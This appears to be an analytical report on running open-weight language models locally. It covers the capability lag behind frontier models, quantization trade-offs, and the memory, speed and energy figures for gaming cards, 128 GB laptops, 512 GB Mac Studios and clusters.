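The method's size limit assumes 4-bit weights, but most of the scores probably come from models running at higher precision. This matters little for a good 4-bit version. According to gmagazine, one 4-bit build of Qwen3.6 27B takes 17.6 GB and averages 84.99 on 15 benchmarks, against 85.07 for the 16-bit original.

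### The best small models of 2026

Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, has no later measurement for a single card, but scores from 2026 allow a rough one.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, which fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. Epoch AI gives the hosted version 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best models reached that level 10 to 11 months earlier. Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 144.6 to the end of March 2025 and o3's 147.1 to mid-April. The small model's score is uncertain, with an interval from 141 to 151. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so that interval covers almost nine months of progress.

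Two dense models do better on a different index. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42, the same as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and Gemma 4 31B a score of 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. The best models in April scored 57. Google released Gemma 4 31B eight months after GPT-5 came out. Its lag behind the best models is at least that long, because GPT-5 at low effort was not the best model at the time and an earlier model may have reached 39 first.

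In August Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Willison (2026) called the score astonishing because it was within one point of that of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 753 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5 led the index that month at 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

One can convert the score of 52 into a lag in months by comparing it with GLM-5.2's score. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open-weight model with the earliest proprietary model that had the same score. GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Qwen3.8 27B came out five months after GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower, so its lag was at least five months.

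| Model for one card | Score | Best model at the time | Frontier lag | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, February 2026 | 144.9 | 156.6 | 10–11 months | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | 39 | 57 | at least 8 months | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.8 27B, August 2026 | 52 | 63 | at least 5 months | Artificial Analysis |

The last two rows come from different versions of the same index, so the rise from 39 to 52 is not an exact measure of progress. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives Qwen3.8's predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B, a score of 38 on the version current in August. Qwen3.8 therefore gained 14 points in one generation and still fits on the same card.

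The lead among small models changes quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranked Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B first, and a newer edition ranks Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini above both.

### The lag for open-weight models of any size

Most lags quoted in policy debates are shorter because they are based partly on models far too large for a gaming card. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on Epoch's index. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months and 7 points.

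The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. For each day in the period, the group took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date at which the frontier was not significantly better. A model could count as caught up even if its score was slightly lower. When the group required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The gap in points suggests a similar lag, since 8 points at 14 points a year is almost seven months.

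Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its separate index of hacking skills, matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in July for the previous version, GLM-5.2. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that model four months behind on short tasks that test one skill and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. In 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

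These figures are a lower limit on the gaming card's lag, because the best open-weight model that fits on the card can't reach a score before the best open-weight model of any size does. They don't set an upper limit, because the models that produce the short lags don't fit. At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 needs about 400 GB, more than the combined memory of twelve RTX 5090s. An owner could stream it from storage, but only at the speeds described earlier.

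The difference between the two lags varies. At the end of February 2026, Kimi K2.5 had the highest score of any open-weight model on the Epoch index, 148.2. The 35-billion-parameter model scored 3.3 points lower, which is about three months at the frontier's pace. By August the difference on the Artificial Analysis index was one point. There is no comparable figure for hacking, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are both too large for the card. A 27-billion-parameter model might match them on general tests but not on attacks.

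### How far to trust the scores

Developers can tune a model to widely used benchmarks, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that small open models were more likely to have been tuned this way. It concluded that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer than its figures. In 2026, it added that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen.

A US government test gives some idea of the size of the effect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it lagged by about six months, compared with the 3.4 months implied by its match with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index. If the same correction applies to Qwen3.8 27B, its lag in August was about eight months rather than five. CAISI did not test that model, and a smaller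 model may need a larger correction.

The index scores also mask uneven abilities. On a test of factual knowledge that penalizes made-up answers, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B –42 and GPT-5 at medium effort –10, but the smaller model was well ahead on agentic tasks, 55 to 46. Longer reasoning does not supply facts that a model never stored, though a model with web access can look many of them up. For a user who needs rare knowledge and has to work offline, models that run on the card are further behind than the index shows.

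The measured gap depends heavily on the test. Ahmad Osman, who builds software for local AI, predicted in his 2026 talk *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090 would run a model in GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. By the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8 27B had nearly fulfilled that prediction by August, two months after GLM-5.2 appeared. Either the forecast was far too cautious, or the index missed much of what makes the larger model better. The results on factual knowledge suggest that the second is at least partly true.

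Memorized answers are a related problem that affects large models too. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same problem in closed models. Memorization can therefore inflate scores on both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the true lag is longer than the scores suggest.

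Artificial Analysis (2026) responded in September by giving more weight to private questions and dropping GPQA Diamond, because the best models were close to the maximum score. GPQA Diamond was one of the four measures used to estimate the 2025 lag, and a test that every model passes makes small models look closer to the frontier than they are. A harder version of the index followed in the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model a score of 20 on this version, compared with 52 on the earlier one. The two scales differ, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from tuning.

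Another bias is that frontier AI companies don't always release their strongest models, as Epoch AI points out, so any lag behind the best public model understates the lag behind the best model in existence. The public figure may still be more useful to defenders, because a hospital that wants to find the vulnerabilities in its network before attackers do can only use models it can access.

The 2026 evidence still fits a lag of 6 to 12 months for one gaming card. Qwen3.8 27B lagged by at least five months on an index that probably favours it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lagged by 11 months, but it activates only 3 billion parameters per token and was not the strongest model of its size.

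### How many copies, and for how long

A lag in months compares the quality of models' work, not how much they get done. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B needs 28.8 minutes per task on the current index while writing 64 tokens per second on a cloud provider's hardware, or about 110,000 tokens per task. With reasoning switched off, it finishes in less than half the time, but its score halves to 10.

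An RTX 5090 can roughly match that speed. If a 4-bit version of the model takes 17.6 GB, the card's memory bandwidth allows about 100 tokens per second in theory and 60 to 80 in practice.

*tasks per day = 1,440 minutes ÷ 28.8 minutes = 50*

The electricity for one task would cost about 6 cents at the card's full 575 watts, compared with $3.53 in the cloud. The owner can therefore run the model for weeks at little expense, but it completes about fifty tasks a day, or a few times as many if the card processes several at once and has enough memory for their caches. A company with thousands of data-centre chips can run tens of thousands of copies of the same model, or of a better one.

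Long attacks need a lot of tokens but not necessarily many machines. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run in a simulated corporate network, where a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. Most of those tokens are text that the agent rereads at each step. If Qwen3.8 27B wrote the same share of tokens as in its index tasks, it would write about 1.3 million, which would take the card five and a half hours. Including reading time, one card could finish perhaps two or three such runs a day. AISI averaged ten runs per model, which would occupy the card for most of a week.

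### One bit per weight

Most gaming cards have less memory than an RTX 5090. The 3.9 GB version of Bonsai 27B, the compressed Qwen3.6 27B that runs on an iPhone, also fits on a card with 8 GB. Each of its weights is either –1 or +1, which takes one bit, and each group of weights shares a 16-bit scale factor. The average that PrismML gives, 1.125 bits per weight, implies groups of 128:

*bits per weight = 1 + 16 ÷ 128 = 1.125*

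A larger "ternary" version also allows zero as a value. In theory it takes 5.9 GB, but Hugging Face's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* lists 7.2 GB in use, probably because the software stores each three-valued weight in two full bits. That leaves almost no room for a KV cache on an 8 GB card, so the one-bit version is the practical choice.

| Ability | 16-bit original | Ternary | One-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
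| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |

These are PrismML's own results. The company writes that tool use stays within a few points of the original. That is fair for the ternary version, but the one-bit version lost 14 points, with failures rising from 20 to 34 in every hundred. An agent has to call tools correctly many times in a row, so this loss matters more for long tasks than one would expect from the overall average.

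The mathematics score fell less, though partly because the tests are easy for a model of this class. The original got 4.7 per cent wrong and the one-bit version 8.3 per cent, so errors rose by about three quarters, slightly more than in tool use. Harder problems would probably have produced a larger drop in the score. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. gmagazine reports that an ordinary 2-bit build of the same model scored 88.9 on a broad test of knowledge but only 57.5 on a recent mathematics competition.

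On an RTX 5090, the one-bit version writes up to 163 tokens per second, compared with a ceiling of about 100 for the 4-bit build. It also uses almost 14 GB less of the card's memory. The one-bit version is no more capable, but the card's owner could run more agents at once, though each would be worse at using tools.

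## A laptop with 128 GB of memory: better models on unchanged hardware

Apple's top MacBook Pro has 128 GB of memory, four times as much as an RTX 5090, but reads it about a third as fast. Apple has sold laptops with this much memory since November 2023. Models have changed far more than the laptop since then, so it is useful for separating progress in models from progress in hardware.

### Five models in two years

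*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community post on Hugging Face, lists the best open-weight model that the top MacBook Pro of the time could run on each of five dates. To qualify, a model had to be already released, fit into 128 GB, and generate at least 5 tokens per second on that laptop. The author normally assumed 4 bits per parameter, but also accepted files that store the experts at about 2 bits and the rest at 8. The scores are from version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

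| Date | Best model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Laptop's memory bandwidth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 400 GB/s | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 400 GB/s | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 546 GB/s | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 546 GB/s | 33 |
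| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 614 GB/s | 47 |

The author's rules imply that the score should never fall. Qwen 2.5 72B was still available in March 2025, so the third entry should be 16. The correction makes little difference to the trend.

A more serious problem is that Artificial Analysis tested the full-precision models on servers, while the laptop runs compressed copies. The author estimates that 4-bit storage lowers a dense model's score by 1 to 3 points and that the 2-bit mixture lowers V4 Flash's score by slightly more. The runner-up in May 2026, the dense Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 and needs only 15 GB at 4 bits. It may well outperform V4 Flash on an actual laptop. Long texts also slow generation, by 30 to 50 per cent beyond about 10,000 tokens, and beyond 64,000 tokens the largest models start to run short of memory.

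The hardware did improve in one respect, memory bandwidth, which grew by about half. Apple found that generation speed rises almost as much as bandwidth. In its test, described in 9to5Mac's *Apple shows how much faster the M5 runs local LLMs* (2025), a base M5 chip with 28 per cent more bandwidth than the M4 generated text 19 to 27 per cent faster.

But all the later models would qualify without the extra bandwidth. Even if V4 Flash stored all its active parameters at 8 bits, it would read 13 GB per token, so the 2023 laptop could generate up to 30 tokens per second. Someone who bought that laptop could have moved from a model that scores 10 to one that scores 47 just by downloading it.

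### Why a doubled score is not a doubled ability

The author describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors can be counted, so twice as many has a clear meaning. An index score is, roughly, the percentage of test questions a model gets right. The same two scores give very different rates, depending on what one chooses to double or halve:

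*score: 10 → 47, doubling every 10.7 months*

*odds of a right answer: 10 to 90 → 47 to 53, doubling every 8 months*

*wrong answers: 90 → 53, halving every 31 months*

The scale also ends at 100, but at the author's rate the score would reach 102 by May 2027. The post forecasts about 75, which would require a much slower rate than the one it reports.

The ratio between two models' scores also depends on how hard the questions are. Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* reports that the official release of V4 Flash scored 50 on the index in August. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) gives its larger successor only 40 in September, most likely because the index was revised that month.

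Comparing models on the same version of the index is safer. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 42 in April. By this measure, the laptop could run a better model in May 2026 than GPT-5 at that setting, which OpenAI had offered nine months earlier.

### Mixture of experts: less to read per token

For more than a year, the best models for the laptop were dense, with about 70 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. At a little over 4 bits each, these take up about 2.7 GB. On the laptop of that time, the speed limits were:

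*Llama 3.3 70B: 546 GB/s ÷ 40 GB ≈ 14 tokens per second*

*gpt-oss-120B: 546 GB/s ÷ 2.7 GB ≈ 200 tokens per second*

The mixture-of-experts design needs less memory bandwidth but more memory capacity, with gpt-oss-120B taking up 63 GB and the dense model about 40 GB. In practice, it generated text about five times as fast, at 40–60 tokens per second instead of 8–12. When the chip has so little to read, the fixed time needed to start many small operations probably makes up more of the total. Better software can recover some of that time. Shivam, in *Perplexity may have a way to run LLMs on consumer hardware*, describes an inference program that Perplexity wrote for a single mixture-of-experts model. On an M5 Max, it generated text up to 1.32 times as fast as Apple's general-purpose program.

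The index score rose from 14 to 33 with gpt-oss-120B, partly because the model is a mixture of experts and partly because it reasons at length before it answers, which Llama 3.3 does not. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes just over three minutes at 50 tokens per second and almost 17 minutes at 10. The faster design made reasoning practical on a laptop, and the model was trained to reason. The series can't show how much of the gain came from the design and how much from the training.

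### Low-bit experts: less to store

At 4 bits, V4 Flash needs 151 GB, too much for the laptop. A developer known as antirez made an 80.8 GB version by storing the experts at about 2 bits per parameter and everything else at 8.

*80.8 GB × 8 ÷ 284 billion parameters ≈ 2.3 bits per parameter*

The average is so low because nearly all the parameters are in the experts. Each expert handles only a small share of the tokens, whereas the attention layers process every token, so errors in the attention layers do more damage. NVIDIA did the same at higher precision when it compressed Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. It stored the experts at 4 bits and left the attention layers at 16. The file shrank from 1,121 GB to 352 GB, with almost no loss on benchmarks.

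Going down to 2 bits is riskier. The conventional "2-bit" build of Qwen3.6 27B lost 12 points in PrismML's tests, even though it uses 2.8 bits per parameter, as The Decoder notes. Keeping the sensitive layers at 8 bits should protect V4 Flash better, but the post includes no test of the compressed file.

DeepSeek's next model in this line does not fit in 128 GB. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives its size as 552 billion parameters, which would take up 138 GB even at exactly 2 bits each.

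### Training: fewer parameters for the same score

The effect of training is clearest when comparing two dense models at the same precision on the same machine. *The LLM Time Machine* does this on a 128 GB M5 Max laptop. The best local model in September 2024 was Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored 71 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The best in April 2026 was Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 86, halving the share of wrong answers. Speed rose from 8 to 22 tokens per second.

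*72 billion ÷ 27 billion parameters ≈ 2.7*

*22 ÷ 8 tokens per second ≈ 2.7*

The gain in speed matches the reduction in size, as the bandwidth formula predicts. The smaller model's higher score cannot come from sparsity, lower precision or a better chip, so it comes mostly from training, including training to reason, along with smaller changes in model design. Better training eases both the memory and bandwidth limits, because a given score requires fewer parameters.

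By August 2026, this trend had removed the laptop's advantage over the gaming card, at least on the index, despite the laptop's additional 96 GB of memory. Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on an RTX 5090, scored 52, two points more than V4 Flash.

More parameters probably still help with factual knowledge. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 43 per cent of Artificial Analysis' factual questions correctly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. The best phone-sized models answered 15 per cent correctly. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not know an answer, it often made one up.

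Long reasoning is slow on the laptop. At 22 tokens per second, Qwen3.8 27B would need 83 minutes to write the 110,000 tokens of an index task. Reasoning also doesn't always help. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) reports a test of Google's Gemma 4 models on a MacBook Pro with 36 GB of memory. The largest of them wrote ten out of ten small programming functions correctly in 51 seconds with reasoning off, but took 14 minutes and got only five right with reasoning on, though ten functions are a small sample. Models of all sizes did well on the routine jobs, such as calling tools and extracting data from text, so an owner gains little on those jobs from a larger model or longer reasoning.

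### Edge0-145B: a model built around the laptop

In November 2026, the company behind the phone model Edge0-35B released Edge0-145B, a 145-billion-parameter model. The company reports that it runs on a laptop at more than 80 tokens per second and uses at most 29 GB of memory. V4 Flash, which is almost twice as large, already ran on a 128 GB laptop in May, although the company presents Edge0-145B as the first open model of its size to run on a personal device. The company's new claim is that a model this large can run on a laptop with much less memory.

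In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, each expert has its own complete set of matrices. Edge0 divides the experts into groups of 64. The experts in each group share two large matrices, and each has only a small set of its own parameters. This reduces the amount of data the computer must store and move without reducing the number of experts.

Edge0 puts the number of active parameters at about 10 billion. *端侧 AI 迎来「高智能」时刻，比肩云端模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), gives 6.6 billion. The two may be counting different parts of the model. At 4 bits plus scale factors, 10 billion parameters take up about 5.6 GB, so generating 80 tokens per second would require reading 450 GB per second from memory, which the M5 Max can do. The model also uses speculative decoding, in which the program guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them all in one pass.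 When the guesses are right, one reading of the weights produces several tokens, so a chip with less memory bandwidth might reach the same speed.

The program divides the model across three kinds of storage. The experts it uses most often stay in the graphics processor's memory. A library of experts, about 40 GB, is in system memory, and another 48 GB of what Edge0 calls vocabulary data is on the drive. While the graphics processor runs the experts in its own memory, the ordinary processor runs others.

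The vocabulary data probably comes from the model that Edge0 started with, which KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026) identifies as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to Diario TI's *Alibaba lleva a producción un modelo multimodal de pesos abiertos*, Alibaba's model has 125 billion parameters in its main network and 51 billion more in tables with entries for short sequences of tokens. At 8 bits per parameter, the tables would take up 51 GB, which many programs would show as about 48 GB. The model looks up only a few entries per token, so the tables can stay on a drive without slowing it much. If Edge0's total of 145 billion parameters includes the tables, its main network has about 94 billion.

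At the reported power of about 120 watts, the energy use is:

*120 watts ÷ 80 tokens per second = 1.5 joules per token*

This is close to the 1 joule that Bonsai 27B uses on an iPhone, and far below the 8 to 10 joules that a dense 70-billion-parameter model uses on the desktop. Generating a million tokens would take about 0.4 kilowatt-hours and cost less than 10 cents. On a 100 watt-hour battery, about the largest that laptops carry, the laptop would run for 50 minutes and generate 240,000 tokens.

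### How 29 GB fits with a 40 GB library

A peak of 29 GB cannot include a 40 GB library held entirely in memory. Both figures could be right on a PC with a separate graphics card, because the card has its own memory. The 29 GB would fit on an RTX 5090, and the library would use 40 GB of the PC's ordinary memory, for a total of 69 GB.

This explanation works less well on a MacBook because, as *Open-weight LLMs put to the test* explains, a Mac's ordinary processor and graphics processor share one pool of memory. On a MacBook, the 29 GB probably leaves out experts that the operating system keeps in spare memory, as the 2.5 GB figure for Edge0-35B on the iPhone seems to. It would then cover the frequently used experts and the model's working data, but not the rest of the library.

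This matters for the smallest laptop that can run the model, for which Edge0 gives a 48 GB machine as an example. With 29 GB in use, it would have 19 GB left for the operating system, other apps and the library, so some experts would have to come from the drive and the model might run below 80 tokens per second. Running at full speed could need up to 69 GB, or less if the frequently used experts are already counted in the 40 GB. KIberblick notes that Edge0 does not say how its test laptop was configured.

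The day after the release, KIberblick found no independent measurements, and the technical report had not been published. The claimed speed is physically plausible, but the evidence for the model's quality comes from Edge0's own tests. In those tests, the model scored 86.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers command-line work, and 64.6 on DeepSWE 1.1, which covers software engineering. According to 极客公园, the DeepSWE score is 53 per cent above that of mainstream on-device models with tens of billions of parameters, while the score for graduate-level science questions is only 1.3 per cent higher. If outside tests confirm this pattern, a larger local model would be worth having mainly for long tasks.

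### When the drive sets the speed

Most of the data that Edge0-145B keeps on the drive is seldom read, but a much larger model has to fetch experts from the drive for every token. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.78 trillion parameters, is the most extreme case anyone has measured on a laptop. The developers of WASTE, a streaming program, report on Moonshot AI's page for the model that they ran it on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory.

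The program keeps in memory the 27 GB that every token uses, and stores the experts on the laptop's internal drive at 3 bits per parameter. Each token needs about 17 GB of expert data, and the drive delivers 12.78 GB per second.

*17 GB ÷ 12.78 GB/s ≈ 1.3 seconds per token*

The laptop generated 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second, or one token about every three seconds. Reading experts from storage took 53.5 per cent of that time, about 1.6 seconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the laptop would generate well under one token per second. With an external USB drive, which read at 0.94 GB per second, each token took 13 seconds.

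A laptop with 128 GB could keep about three tokens' worth of experts in memory, and many of the experts needed for the next token could already be among them. The M5 Max also has more than twice the memory bandwidth of the test machine's M5 Pro, which would shorten the rest of the work. Together, these two differences might bring the speed to about 1 token per second.

Streaming is much faster when a model reads less per token. The flash-moe program ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 5.74 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory, according to TweakTown. At 2 bits each, the model's 17 billion active parameters take up about 4.3 GB, a quarter of what Kimi K3 reads per token. The reported speed would require reading 24 GB per second, but the drive supplies at most 17.5 GB, so more than a quarter of the data must have come from memory. The developer's first attempt ran at 0.28 tokens per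 second, and reaching 5.74 took over 90 experiments.

In August, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points more than Qwen3.8 27B. On the 64 GB laptop, it would run at about one seventieth of the smaller model's speed, and an index task of 110,000 tokens would take almost four days. The program reads prompts hardly any faster than it generates text, reaching only 0.47 tokens per second even when it processes 64 tokens together, so an agent would need almost six hours to read 10,000 tokens of source code before writing anything.

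## A desktop with 512 GB of memory: the largest models one person can run

Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio offers up to 512 GB of memory, four times as much as the best MacBook Pro, and reads it twice as fast, at 1.2 TB per second. It fits on a desk and runs from a wall socket, but few people can afford it. Apple held back the 512 GB version until late October 2026, and TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* gives a starting price of $22,299. The previous model, the M3 Ultra, cost $9,499 with the same amount of memory in March 2025, but Apple stopped selling that version a year later, during the memory shortage. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* put the wait for a new machine at 13 to 15 weeks.

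### What fits

By default, macOS lets the graphics processor use only about three quarters of the memory. Pinggy describes a command that raises the limit to 472 GB and leaves 40 GB for the operating system. These memory figures are in binary gigabytes, which are 7 per cent larger than the decimal gigabytes normally used for model files, so a model can use about 507 GB in decimal units.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size at about 4 bits | Fits in 507 GB? |
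|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 427 billion | 23 billion | 240 GB | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 743 billion | 40 billion | 418 GB | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 40 billion | 467 GB | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 641 GB | At 3 bits, 385–470 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 862 GB | Not at 4 bits |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB | No, 610 GB even at 1 bit |

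The figures come from Pinggy. Its figures for GLM-5.3 and for the lower precisions come from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same design, so the difference in file size comes from the compression. The smaller file averages 4.5 bits per parameter and the larger one about 5, because Unsloth keeps the most sensitive layers at higher precision. The parameter count itself varies between sources. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* counts 753 billion in the published file, about 10 billion more than the table. That is roughly the size of one layer of experts:

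*256 experts × 3 matrices × 6,144 × 2,048 ≈ 9.7 billion parameters*

The higher count probably includes an extra layer that the model uses for speculative decoding.

GLM-5.3 fits with about 40 GB to spare. Pinggy considers it a very tight fit, but it compares the model's size in decimal units (467 GB) with the available memory in binary units (472 GB). *GLM-5.3-DQ4-Q5-q8*, a model card from mlx-community, a group of volunteers who convert models for Macs, also describes the 4-bit version as a comfortable fit on a 512 GB Mac Studio. The volunteers used the spare memory for a slightly larger version, with the experts at 4 and 5 bits and everything else at 8.

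The spare memory has to hold the KV cache. In *GLM-5-4bit_副本*, a benchmark result shared by a user of oMLX, a program for running models on Macs, the closely related GLM-5 used about 0.76 MB more memory for each additional token of text. At that rate, 40 GB is enough for about 52,000 tokens, a twentieth of the million that GLM-5.3 supports. The smaller GLM-5.2 file leaves room for about 117,000 tokens.

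Kimi K3 can run on the desktop only by streaming from storage. Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* measured a drive read speed of 11 GB per second. Running the 3-bit version that ran on a 64 GB laptop, the desktop could keep nearly half of the experts in memory and would fetch about 9 GB per token from the drive. That would allow roughly one token per second, which is three times the laptop's speed but still too slow for most work.

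### What low precision costs

Pinggy lists Unsloth's measurements for four versions of GLM-5.3. The bits per parameter are the file size divided by 753 billion.

| Version | File size | Actual bits per parameter | Top-1 accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit | 562.5 GB | 6.0 | 95.8% | 2.68 |
| 4-bit | 467.3 GB | 5.0 | 94.3% | 2.70 |
| 2-bit | 238.6 GB | 2.5 | 78.5% | 3.74 |
| 1-bit | 216.7 GB | 2.3 | 72.6% | 4.61 |

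Top-1 accuracy in this kind of test usually means how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token matches the original's, not how often the model answers questions correctly. At 4 bits, their first choices differ about once every 18 tokens, at 2 bits about once every 5, and at 1 bit about once every 4. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a synonym. But a wrong digit or variable name can make everything after it wrong, and an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens per task has many chances to make such an error.

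Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a text. A value of 2.7 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Perplexity hardly changes between 5 and 4 bits, but rises steeply below 4 bits.

Going from 5 bits to 4 saves 95 GB and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. Going from 4 to 2 saves another 229 GB but lowers accuracy by almost 16 points. Going from 2 to 1 saves only 22 GB and lowers accuracy by 6 more. The lowest practical precision for GLM-5.3 on this machine is 4 bits, since that version fits and the next two in the table are much less accurate.

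The table leaves out 3-bit versions, for which the evidence is more mixed. The mlx-community card cites a study of DeepSeek models in which a carefully designed 3-bit version performed about as well as a 4-bit one on most tasks. If that holds for other models, the desktop could run the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7-Code at 3 bits without much loss of performance.

Kimi K2.7-Code has almost the same perplexity at 4 bits (1.8420) as in Unsloth's lossless version (1.8419). The lossless file is only 595 GB, or 4.8 bits per parameter, so the developer must have released most of the model at about 4 bits already, leaving little to compress. Pinggy cites Kimi as evidence that 4-bit storage loses almost no quality, but GLM-5.3, which Z.ai also publishes at 16 bits, gives a better idea of how much quality a model loses when it is compressed after training. At 2 bits, even Kimi's perplexity rises to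 2.41.

### How fast it runs

As of early December, nobody appears to have published a speed for GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 on a single 512 GB M5 Ultra, so the M3 Ultra is the best basis for an estimate. Pinggy reports 17.7 tokens per second for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits. A user's post on Hugging Face, *Benchmarks on M3 Ultra 512GB (oMLX v0.5.1)*, gives about 15, or 19 with speculative decoding.

*weights read per token = 40 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 22.5 GB*

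*M3 Ultra: 819 GB/s ÷ 22.5 GB ≈ 36 tokens per second at most*

*M5 Ultra: 1,200 GB/s ÷ 22.5 GB ≈ 53 tokens per second at most*

The M3 Ultra reached about half its ceiling. At the same fraction, the M5 Ultra would run at 26 tokens per second on short texts. In the oMLX test of GLM-5, speed dropped from 17.1 tokens per second on a text of 1,000 tokens to 12.9 on one of 16,000.

Tests on the 256 GB version of the M5 Ultra suggest that newer models and better software can increase speed. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 80-core 256GB (oMLX oQ4h + MTP)* (2026) lists 52 to 56 tokens per second for Hy4 Flash, a smaller model from the Chinese company Tencent, with prompts of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The machine read those prompts at about 2,600 tokens per second. Tom's Hardware ran GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter relative of GLM-5.3, with two programs, and one generated text three times as fast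 as the other on average. An estimate for a new machine can therefore be far off even when the bandwidth is known.

### Clusters

A person with more money can connect several Mac Studios by Thunderbolt cable and run one model across all of them. The simplest method gives each machine some of the model's layers. The machines process each token one after another, so the cluster gains memory but not speed. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) found that a program using this method became slower as machines were added.

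The alternative is to split every layer, so that all the machines read their share of the weights at the same time. They then have to exchange results, typically twice per layer, and the delay of each exchange adds up. Remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one computer reads another's memory directly, reduced this delay from 300 microseconds to less than 50. For a model with GLM-5.2's 78 layers, the difference is large:

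*78 layers × 2 exchanges × 300 microseconds ≈ 47 milliseconds per token*

*78 layers × 2 exchanges × 50 microseconds ≈ 8 milliseconds per token*

At 47 milliseconds, the exchanges alone would limit the cluster to 21 tokens per second, however fast its memory.

Geerling tested four M3 Ultras, lent by Apple, that together had 1.5 TB of memory and cost just under $40,000. They ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model that takes up more than 600 GB, at around 30 tokens per second. Geerling reports a power draw of under 250 watts, apparently for each machine. All four would then draw less than a kilowatt and use at most 33 joules per token. The software was a prerelease version and sometimes crashed. Because there were no Thunderbolt 5 switches, every Mac needed a cable to every other Mac. Geerling had seen no clusters of more than four.

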